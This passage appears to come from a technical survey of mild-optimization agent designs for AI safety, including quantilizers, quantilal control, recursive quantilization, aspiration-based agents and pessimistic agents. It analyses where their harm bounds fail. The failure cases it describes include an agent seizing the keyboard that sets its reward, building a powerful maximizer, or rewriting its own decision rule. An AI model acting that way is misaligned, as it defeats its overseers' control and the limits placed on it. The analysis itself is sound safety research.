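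Commitment is also awkward when something happens that no policy covered, such as a child wandering into the spray booth. The designers could let the agent reconsider in an emergency, but they would need to define an emergency and further limit what the agent may do.

### Carrying forward the unused allowance

A more flexible agent tracks how far it has departed from γ. If its history so far is ρ times as likely under its own policy as under γ, and its total limit is B, it allows itself a ratio of at most B/ρ for everything that remains. The product of the two ratios therefore never exceeds B.

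In the two-job example, this rule reproduces the original plan. After a first score of 0.95, the agent has an allowance of 2.2 left, so it samples from the top 1/2.2 (about 45%) of options. Whenever the agent controls the whole sequence, it later wants to do exactly what it planned earlier. The rule is consistent because it measures departures from the start of the job instead of from the present moment.

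The allowance can also grow. A first score of 0.501 is far less likely under the agent's rule than under γ (ρ = 0.008), so an agent that gets this score has an allowance of 1,000 left and picks from the top 0.1% in the second job. In that job, it behaves almost like a maximizer. The guarantee still holds because the agent gets a first score of 0.501 or lower only about four times in a million, but this offers little reassurance to someone who first encounters the agent on one of those occasions.

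When new information may arrive later, the agent has to decide how much of its allowance to use before it knows what it will learn. Suppose B = 10 and there are two jobs with evenly spread scores, but after finishing the first, the agent may learn that the second is ten times as important as usual.

| Use of the allowance | Total if the second job is ordinary | Total if it is ten times as important |
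|---|---|---|
| All on the first job | 1.45 | 5.95 |
| Split equally | 1.68 | 9.26 |
| All saved for the second job | 1.45 | 10.00 |

An agent that has used up its allowance must copy the painter from then on, however useful further selection would be. It can't give itself a new allowance without breaking the limit it accepted at the start.

The designers can renew the agent's allowance by declaring that a new job has begun. If they do this for every car, the agent becomes useful again, but the limit on total harm again depends on whether the harm from different cars adds up. In the solvent example, ten one-day jobs are as dangerous as one ten-day job with a new allowance each morning.

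### Consistency through recursion

A maximizer's plans stay consistent over time because today's average equals the average of tomorrow's possible averages (the law of iterated expectations). Other summaries of a distribution, such as the median, lack this property. Suppose three futures are equally likely, each with three equally likely scores. The scores are 0, 1 and 1 in each of the first two futures, and 0, 0 and 0 in the third. The medians are 1, 1 and 0, and the median of those is 1. But five of the nine scores are 0, so the overall median is 0. An agent that cared about the median could therefore value the same plan differently before and after learning which future it was in.

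Economists have studied agents that maximize a chosen quantile of their utility. *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* (de Castro and Galvao, 2018) keeps such an agent's choices consistent over time by making its preferences recursive, so that the agent values today's options using the values it will assign tomorrow. The paper recovers the standard results about planning over time even though quantiles don't obey the law of iterated expectations. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, written with Nunes, extends this to cases where both chance events and the agent's choices affect the next situation. It establishes the principle of optimality for these cases too, which lets an agent plan by solving one step at a time.

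These agents maximize an unusual quantity and have no limit on harm. For example, an agent that maximizes its 10% quantile takes no account of how bad the worst tenth of outcomes are.

The same recursive approach can be applied to quantilizers. An agent could apply q afresh at every step and value each situation assuming it will keep doing so. Its plans would then agree with its later behavior, but it would be no safer, because its ratio over T steps could still be as large as (1/q)^T.

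### Quantilal control

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy found a version of quantilization that avoids this growth in a large class of problems. The agent acts in a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each state s has a known reward U(s).

Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost has the same structure. Each state has an unknown penalty P(s) ≥ 0, and the total cost adds up the penalties over time, with the same discounting of later times as for rewards. Let Z_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s. The designers assume that the reference policy's average penalty, Σ Z_γ(s)P(s), is at most k. A policy is quantilal if it has the highest guaranteed value of reward minus penalty over all penalties that fit this assumption. By the argument from the one-step case, that guaranteed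 value is

Σ Z_π(s)U(s) − k · max_s Z_π(s)/Z_γ(s).

The ratio now compares time spent in states, so it doesn't multiply with every decision. If γ spends 10% of its time in the "pouring" state, the agent can spend at most 100% there, so the ratio is at most 10 however long the job lasts. A penalty on "pouring" can represent the damage if each pour of solvent does separate damage, but not if the damage comes only from ten pours in a row. The states would then have to count consecutive pours, and since γ hardly ever reaches ten, the ratio for the ten-pour state could be enormous, as it should be. In Taylor's trading example, the states would have to record every trade so far. Assuming additivity therefore means assuming that the designers' list of states includes everything that harm depends on.

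If the agent could divide its time freely among states, this would be ordinary quantilization with Z_γ as the reference distribution. Usually it can't, because it must pass through some states to reach others, and the answer then has no simple description as a top fraction.

Kosoy proves that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the time and the current state. The proof replaces any policy that uses its full history with one that, at each time and in each state, takes actions with the same average frequencies. Both policies spend the same time in every state, so they have the same guarantee. If the discounting is geometric, meaning that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, similar averaging over time gives a policy that depends only on the state. This policy may have to choose at random, unlike an ordinary optimal policy. Its guaranteed value also approaches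 a limit as the agent becomes more patient, provided γ depends only on the state.

The agent can find such a policy in reasonable time. Let x(s, a) be the share of time that it spends taking action a in state s. The task is to choose these shares and a ratio limit B to maximize

Σ x(s, a)U(s) − kB,

where the agent's total time in each state is at most B · Z_γ(s). Further equations require the shares to match the way that actions lead from one state to the next. Every term is linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, and standard algorithms solve those in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With 20 states and ten actions in each there are 201 unknowns, compared with 10²⁰ deterministic policies. Kosoy's own algorithm solves a related linear program for the guaranteed value and then searches for a policy that achieves it. A later note adds that an exact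 policy is also computable in polynomial time.

These results assume the agent knows the whole process in advance. Kosoy listed learning in an unknown process as future work, and hoped a reference policy that rarely leads into irreversible traps could help the agent avoid them while it learns.

### The starting state

Unlike an ordinary optimal policy in a Markov decision process, a quantilal policy can depend on where the agent starts. The starting state affects how much time γ spends in the other states, and so how large the hidden penalties could be.

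Suppose that a painter who starts in the open workshop spends only 1% of the working time in a sealed garage. With k = 0.01, the highest possible penalty for the garage is 0.01/0.01 = 1. A painter who starts in the garage spends half the time there, so the highest possible penalty is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. An agent that moves from the workshop to the garage and recalculates with the garage as its starting state will therefore lower the garage's highest possible penalty by a factor of 50, though it has learned nothing new about the garage.

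The agent can avoid this by keeping the policy it calculated at the start. If that policy depends only on the present state, the agent doesn't need a record of its past departures from γ. Whether it would endorse the policy later depends on what it thinks the penalties are. The game between agent and adversary has a worst-case penalty function P*, and the quantilal policy is a best response to it. If the agent holds P* fixed and maximizes U − P*, the policy still looks optimal in every state it reaches, for the same reason that the maximizer was consistent.

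But other policies may look equally good. When the quantilal policy mixes two actions, both have the same value under P*, so the agent is indifferent between mixing them and always taking the riskier one. If it stops mixing, its ratio can rise and it may lose the guarantee. Quantilal control is therefore reflectively consistent when the agent remembers where it started, but it is not stable in these cases.

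### Letting the quantilizer choose its own standards

Abram Demski's recursive quantilization makes self-endorsement part of the design. *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a system that answers questions, including which distribution over such systems is safe and how to score them. People supply the first distribution and scoring rule. A quantilizer then selects a new set of systems, which supply the distribution and scoring rule for the next round. This repeats until another round would change nothing. Different, independently selected systems supply the standards for each choice, so no system evaluates itself.

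An agent at an equilibrium of this process would endorse its own standards, but the bound on harm may become useless before the process gets there. If the safe distribution has a probability c of producing a catastrophic system, one round raises this to at most c/q, and the bounds add up over the rounds. With c = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01, the bound for each round is 10⁻⁴, and the total reaches 1 after 10,000 rounds. Errors also carry over into later rounds, because a badly chosen scoring rule can select a bad system, which then proposes the next scoring rule.

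Demski expects the first round to be difficult as well. For every system that fits the human data and has the intended values, there may be many that fit the data less well but have different and equally coherent values. If these are more common than good systems, c is larger than the q needed to find a good one, so c/q exceeds 1 and provides no protection. Demski also sees no guarantee that the successive standards are consistent with one another. Someone might be able to offer the system a series of bets, each acceptable at the time, that together guarantee it a loss.

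One suggested repair is to sample only systems close to the present one, so that the quantilizer has to improve a good system instead of finding one. Another is to continue only if each round improves on the last, perhaps by halving the chance of catastrophe. If that chance started at c and halved every round, the total risk would be at most 2c/q, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the example. Demski suggests the halving only tentatively, and systems from earlier rounds would estimate the risk, so a single bad estimate could invalidate the bound. Closeness is also hard to define. A neighboring system might give almost the same answers and keep the same scoring rule, except for a slight change that favors a successor with the opposite values.

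## Do target-seeking or pessimistic agents meet the requirements better?

A quantilizer limits harm by staying close to a reference policy, so its designers have to find a safe policy and keep the agent close to it over many decisions. An aspiration-based agent instead aims for a particular score, not the highest one it can get. A pessimistic agent maximizes, but it judges each plan by the worst of several plausible views of the world, and when its own plans look poor, it lets a human choose.

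### Aiming for a number

In the SatisfIA project, designers pick a quantity, such as the number of apples in a household, and tell the agent what the expected total should be when the task ends. They don't assume that more is better. Unlike a satisficer, which may exceed its threshold, this agent has to match its target.

Suppose one action has an expected total of 2, another has 10, and the target is 4. The agent takes the higher-valued action with probability

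p = (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25,

which gives an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.

For longer tasks, *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives a procedure that passes the target from one step to the next. The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals that it could achieve from each situation and after each action. Call these its attainable ranges. At each decision, the agent then does the following:

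1. It gives each action its own target, which is the number in that action's attainable range closest to the current target.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. It carries out the chosen action and observes the new situation.
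5. It sets a new target at the same relative position in the new situation's range as the old target had in the action's range.

Suppose an agent has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. A bus gets it to the market two times out of three, and there it can buy three apples or six. Taking the bus can yield an average of 2 to 4 apples, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the agent reaches the market, the range becomes 3 to 6. Its new target is again a quarter of the way up, at 3.75, so it buys six apples with probability 0.25 and three otherwise. If the bus is late, it comes home with nothing. The average is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

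The expected total exactly equals the target if the target starts within the attainable range and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof also works backwards from the end of the task. Step 3 keeps the average equal to the target when the agent chooses, and step 5 does the same when the world responds, because the rescaling is linear.

A target-seeking agent satisfies the usefulness requirement more directly than a quantilizer does. Designers can pick any attainable target above the reference policy's average, and the agent will meet it. But if they set the target at the top of the attainable range, the agent becomes a maximizer.

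### Extreme ways to reach a moderate average

An agent can also hit its target in expectation by tossing a biased coin once, then maximizing or minimizing for the rest of the task depending on the result. If the target were a pre-industrial global temperature, such an agent might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

The step-by-step procedure makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the apple buyer can also walk to the market, which always gets it there, or stay at home. Walking has a range of 3 to 6, so its target is 3. The agent can walk with probability 5/6 and stay at home with probability 1/6. If it walks, it must then buy as few apples as possible. Whenever the current target lies outside the range of the action taken, the agent behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on.

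Rescaling the target for every action would avoid more of these extremes but make the results less predictable. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one in total. Under the standard procedure, it always buys exactly one. With rescaling, it has a 50% chance of buying an apple each day, so it gets none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time.

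### Several goals at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities, with a region as the target instead of a number. For example, an agent might have to buy any mix of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each. The region can also set bounds on the probabilities of events, such as at least 0.95 for a pink car and at most 0.001 for a blocked fire exit.

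With two quantities, each policy's pair of expected totals is a point on a plane. The agent finds three policies whose points form a triangle that overlaps the target region and uses the triangle in place of the attainable range. With d quantities, it needs d + 1 such policies. These policies only mark out what is attainable, and the designers don't have to trust any of them.

At each decision, the agent freely picks any available action, then adds counteracting actions to pull the average back to the target. It gives the free action as much probability as it can. With a target of 4 and a counteracting action worth 2, a free action worth 10 gets a probability of 0.25, and one worth 6 gets 0.5. If any average from 3 to 5 were acceptable, the action worth 10 could get 0.375.

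The method is also fast. Preparation time is proportional to the number of ways an action can lead from one situation to another. The time for each decision is proportional to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of situations. Dima and colleagues haven't proved how long it takes to find the d + 1 policies, but in their tests on random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d. Their guarantee covers finite tasks in which no situation recurs, and the agent must know the probability of each outcome of its actions.

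### Using the free choice for safety

Many different policies will usually hit a moderate target. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes choosing a safer one from among them, using general criteria that don't depend on knowing what people value.

Dima and colleagues suggest several such criteria. The agent could prefer actions that make the final total less variable, or actions that stay close to a default policy learned from humans. They also define a "disordering potential", which is the entropy of the most unpredictable future the agent could bring about from a given situation. When every action has only one possible result, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures available.

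The agent chooses an action at random, giving each one a weight that falls exponentially as its penalty rises. Suppose the weight is e^(−penalty), and one action leads to a workshop with eight possible futures while another leads to a chemical plant's control room with a million. The agent is then 125,000 times less likely to choose the control room. Dima and colleagues advise against simply taking the action with the lowest penalty, because optimizing a safety measure too hard could also have unintended consequences.

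These criteria are reasonable guesses about what makes an action dangerous, but an action can do harm without leaving many possible futures. Emptying a drum of solvent into a river and ending the job leaves only one future, so its disordering potential is 0, which is better than the workshop's. Dima and colleagues also argue that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is true only if harmful actions are rare among the options, and they may not be rare among the ways of reaching an ambitious target.

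### A target doesn't limit hidden costs

In the painter example, the brush, the spray gun and the paint plant produce a pink car with probabilities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.9999. Suppose the target is 0.98 and the reference cost k is 0.01. Each agent in the table meets the target exactly.

| How the agent reaches 0.98 | Largest probability ratio | Worst-case expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brush 25%, spray gun 75% | 1.88 | 0.019 |
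| Brush 40%, paint plant 60% | 601 | 6.01 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.534 | 1.87 | 0.019 |

The basic procedure doesn't favor the first mixture over the second. If the agent used an action the painter never takes, its expected hidden cost would have no limit. Aspiration-based agents therefore don't satisfy bounded expected harm. They also aren't robust to unknown costs, because true performance is the target minus an unlimited hidden cost.

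Designers who trust the reference policy γ could also limit an aspiration-based agent's probability ratio. For a single decision with a target above γ's average score, a quantilizer whose average score equals the target has the lowest possible ratio. This follows from the proof that no agent with the same ratio limit scores higher than a quantilizer. So when γ is trustworthy, the safest aspiration-based agent is a quantilizer with q set to meet the target.

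A penalty for departing from a default policy is weaker than such a limit. Dima and colleagues measure the departure with KL divergence, which limits expected harm only if large harms are exponentially rare. They also weigh the divergence against other considerations, so the agent may accept a large divergence to satisfy those.

### Would a target-seeking agent build a maximizer?

Like Armstrong's agent with an upper and a lower bound, a target-seeking agent can accept a small chance of creating a maximizer. Here the decision procedure itself introduces this chance by randomizing between "build the maximizer" and "do nothing" so that the average meets the target.

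A more controllable optimizer is a bigger problem. Suppose the target is ten paperclips. If the agent could instruct a powerful planner to make any number of paperclips from 0 to 1,000, the attainable range for building the planner would include ten. The agent could then build the planner every time and instruct it to make ten. Whether it does so depends on the safety criteria, and no theorem limits the probability that it will, so the requirement about stronger optimizers is not met.

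The result for reflective consistency is better. By the theorem, if an agent expects to keep using the procedure, its expected result is exactly its target, so it accepts its own rule. This holds at later steps as long as the agent remembers its adjusted target. If the apple buyer went back to its original target of 2.5 at the market, it would buy three apples every time, and the overall average would drop to 2.

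The rule is not reflectively stable, though, because the agent would also accept any other rule with the same expected total, including the coin toss between maximizing and minimizing. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* assumes that designers hard-code the decision procedure and that the agent is separate from its environment. These assumptions simplify the early theory, but they exclude the possibility that the agent could change its own code.

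### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies a different kind of agent, which learns from rewards. The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any sequence of actions. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities on new evidence. Before each decision, it takes the world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

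The example below has three world-models and two plans.

| | Model A (probability 0.90) | Model B (0.08) | Model C (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the spray gun | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Commission the paint plant | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only models A and B. The plant's worst value is 0.9 and the spray gun's is 0.7, so the agent commissions the plant. With β = 0.99, it must also consider model C. The plant's worst value drops to 0, so the agent uses the spray gun. β is thus a mildness parameter, although the agent always maximizes the worst value across the models it considers.

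Pessimism discourages trying anything new, so the agent also has a mentor, who may be a human. At each step, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses when all the agent's plans have a worst-case value of 0.

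Cohen and Hutter's results depend on these assumptions:

- The true environment is one of the world-models, and the mentor's true policy is one of the mentor-models.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards that the agent really receives never fall below some positive minimum.
- For the safety results, the list contains every world-model up to some level of computational complexity, and checking whether the event in question has happened is simple enough to fit within that level.

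They don't assume that situations ever repeat or that mistakes are reversible. For an agent acting in the real world, this is a considerable advantage over the usual theory.

### Doing at least as well as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any margin, however small. The probability of asking the mentor also falls to 0. The theorem gives no time by which either happens. They point out that general limits on an agent's losses are impossible in environments this broad, because the agent might fall into a trap it can't escape.

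Usefulness requires doing better than the reference policy, which here is the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent does so in a small example. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The only argument given for realistic tasks is informal. Roughly, we can expect an agent with β = 0.99 to exploit any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and people very often miss such patterns. This seems plausible for β = 0.99, but the safety theorem may need β to be much closer to 1.

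### Avoiding what has never happened

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, whether or not the designers have thought of it. It must be possible to tell from the agent's observations and actions whether E has happened. The proof has five steps:

1. Let μ be the true world-model. Construct a second model, μ_E, that agrees with μ until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever afterwards.
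2. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so the probability of μ_E stays at a fixed fraction c_E of the probability of μ.
3. Evidence is unlikely to count heavily against the truth. The chance that the probability of μ ever falls to 1/x of its starting value is at most 1/x.
4. If μ_E has a probability above 1 − β, the agent must include it, because the other models can't add up to more than β.
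5. Any plan that causes E immediately then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a plan with a positive value or, if there is none, lets the mentor decide.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the starting probability of the true model. The mentor may still cause E when it is choosing.

This works well in the solvent example, where pouring on ten days in a row poisons the river. For a pessimistic agent with the painter as its mentor, the tenth pour in a row is an unprecedented event that is easy to check for. If β is high enough, the agent will probably stop at nine, even if no one has told it about the river.

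The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose μ_E takes 20 more bits to describe than μ, so that c_E is about one in a million, and a long period of mentor-led training has already brought w(μ) close to 1. Keeping the probability of causing E to about 1% then requires a β of about 1 − 10⁻⁸. At β = 0.99, the formula gives an upper bound of about 10,000, but a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. The informal case for usefulness therefore relies on a level of pessimism at which this guarantee doesn't limit the probability of causing E.

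The theorem also applies to useful events as well as harmful ones. If the mentor has never designed a working engine of some kind, the first working design is an unprecedented event too. If β is high enough to rule out a catastrophe, and the successful design is as easy to describe as the catastrophe, the agent will probably avoid causing either one unless the mentor takes the decisive step. Pessimism is therefore better suited to improving the reliability of familiar work than to tasks where the mentor has always failed.

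### Harm that has happened before

A precedent removes the protection. Suppose the mentor is the painter, and the paint plant's hidden cost of 10 never affects the reward. After enough jobs with a plant, models that predict a poor reward for the plant may have almost no probability left. The agent might then commission the plant every time, which would raise its expected hidden cost from 0.01 to 10. Cohen and Hutter's theorems don't rule this out, so the agent does not satisfy bounded expected harm for any fixed multiple B.

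They do prove a weaker connection to the mentor. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action that the mentor would never take approaches 0, if a simple enough check can identify such actions. But this result doesn't rule out an action that the mentor takes one time in a billion, and people may have a tiny probability of doing almost anything.

The agent is robust to some unknown costs but not others. If all the hidden cost comes from one event that the mentor never causes, then by the theorem the probability of that event is below some δ. If the cost also can't exceed L, the expected hidden cost is at most δL, which is 0.1 when δ is 1% and L is 10. When L is unlimited or the harm has a precedent, this limit no longer guarantees a minimum level of true performance, so the full requirement is not met.

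Cohen and Hutter also give an informal reason why pessimism might help with faulty rewards. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards on a keyboard. One world-model predicts that the reward is whatever number someone enters, so the agent could get a high reward by seizing the keyboard. Another predicts that the reward reflects how satisfied the operators are, in which case seizing the keyboard would lead to a low reward. A pessimistic agent that includes both models expects a low reward from seizing the keyboard. Ordinary evidence may never distinguish the two models, so pessimism is more promising here than in the paint plant case, but Cohen and Hutter say they have not settled the matter.

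### Successors and changes of mind

The theorem helps with the requirement about stronger optimizers. With at least the same probability as before, no plan that causes an unprecedented event has a positive worst-case value at the moment it causes the event. So a sufficiently pessimistic agent has no incentive to build a stronger optimizer if, in its experience, nobody has built one yet. This result is about the agent's incentive, whereas the quantilizer's limit is only about the probability that it acts. However, the result stops applying once the mentor has built a stronger optimizer, and a mentor who is a software engineer might do that on the first day. The agent therefore meets the requirement only for the first optimizer of a given kind, and only when a simple check can recognize it.

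A small example shows that reflective consistency fails. Suppose the agent is considering two world-models, and under both, the next job is equally likely to be a car or a van. The agent can use new or old paint for a car but has no choice for a van.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Car, new paint | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Car, old paint | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Van | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Before it learns which job it has, the agent compares whole plans. New paint averages 0.55 under model A and 0.6 under model B, so its worst case is 0.55. Old paint averages 0.25 and 0.7, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent therefore plans to use new paint. Once it learns that the job is a car, the worst case is 0.2 for new paint and 0.4 for old paint, so it switches to old paint. At the start, it would have preferred a rule that held it to the original plan.

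The agent may never act on this preference. Rewriting its own rule would be unprecedented, so high pessimism would discourage that too, if the world-models can represent the agent's code. The reversal also doesn't weaken the safety theorem, because the proof covers what the agent actually does at each step.

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating the agent picks the worst model afresh at each future step instead of choosing one worst model for the whole plan. In this example, it would plan to use old paint from the beginning and keep to that plan. By the original definition, however, the plan's worst case would be only 0.25, so the algorithm doesn't always approximate the policy that the theorems describe.

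It is also far too slow to run, because the algorithm considers every possible history up to a planning horizon. If rewards lose 1% of their weight with each step and the agent's values must be accurate to within 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. With only ten combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, there are 10⁴⁵⁹ histories. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate, and hope that its guarantees will still hold for the approximations. If an approximation left out μ_E, the fourth step of the safety proof would fail, and designers who don't know what E is can't check whether their shortened list includes μ_E.
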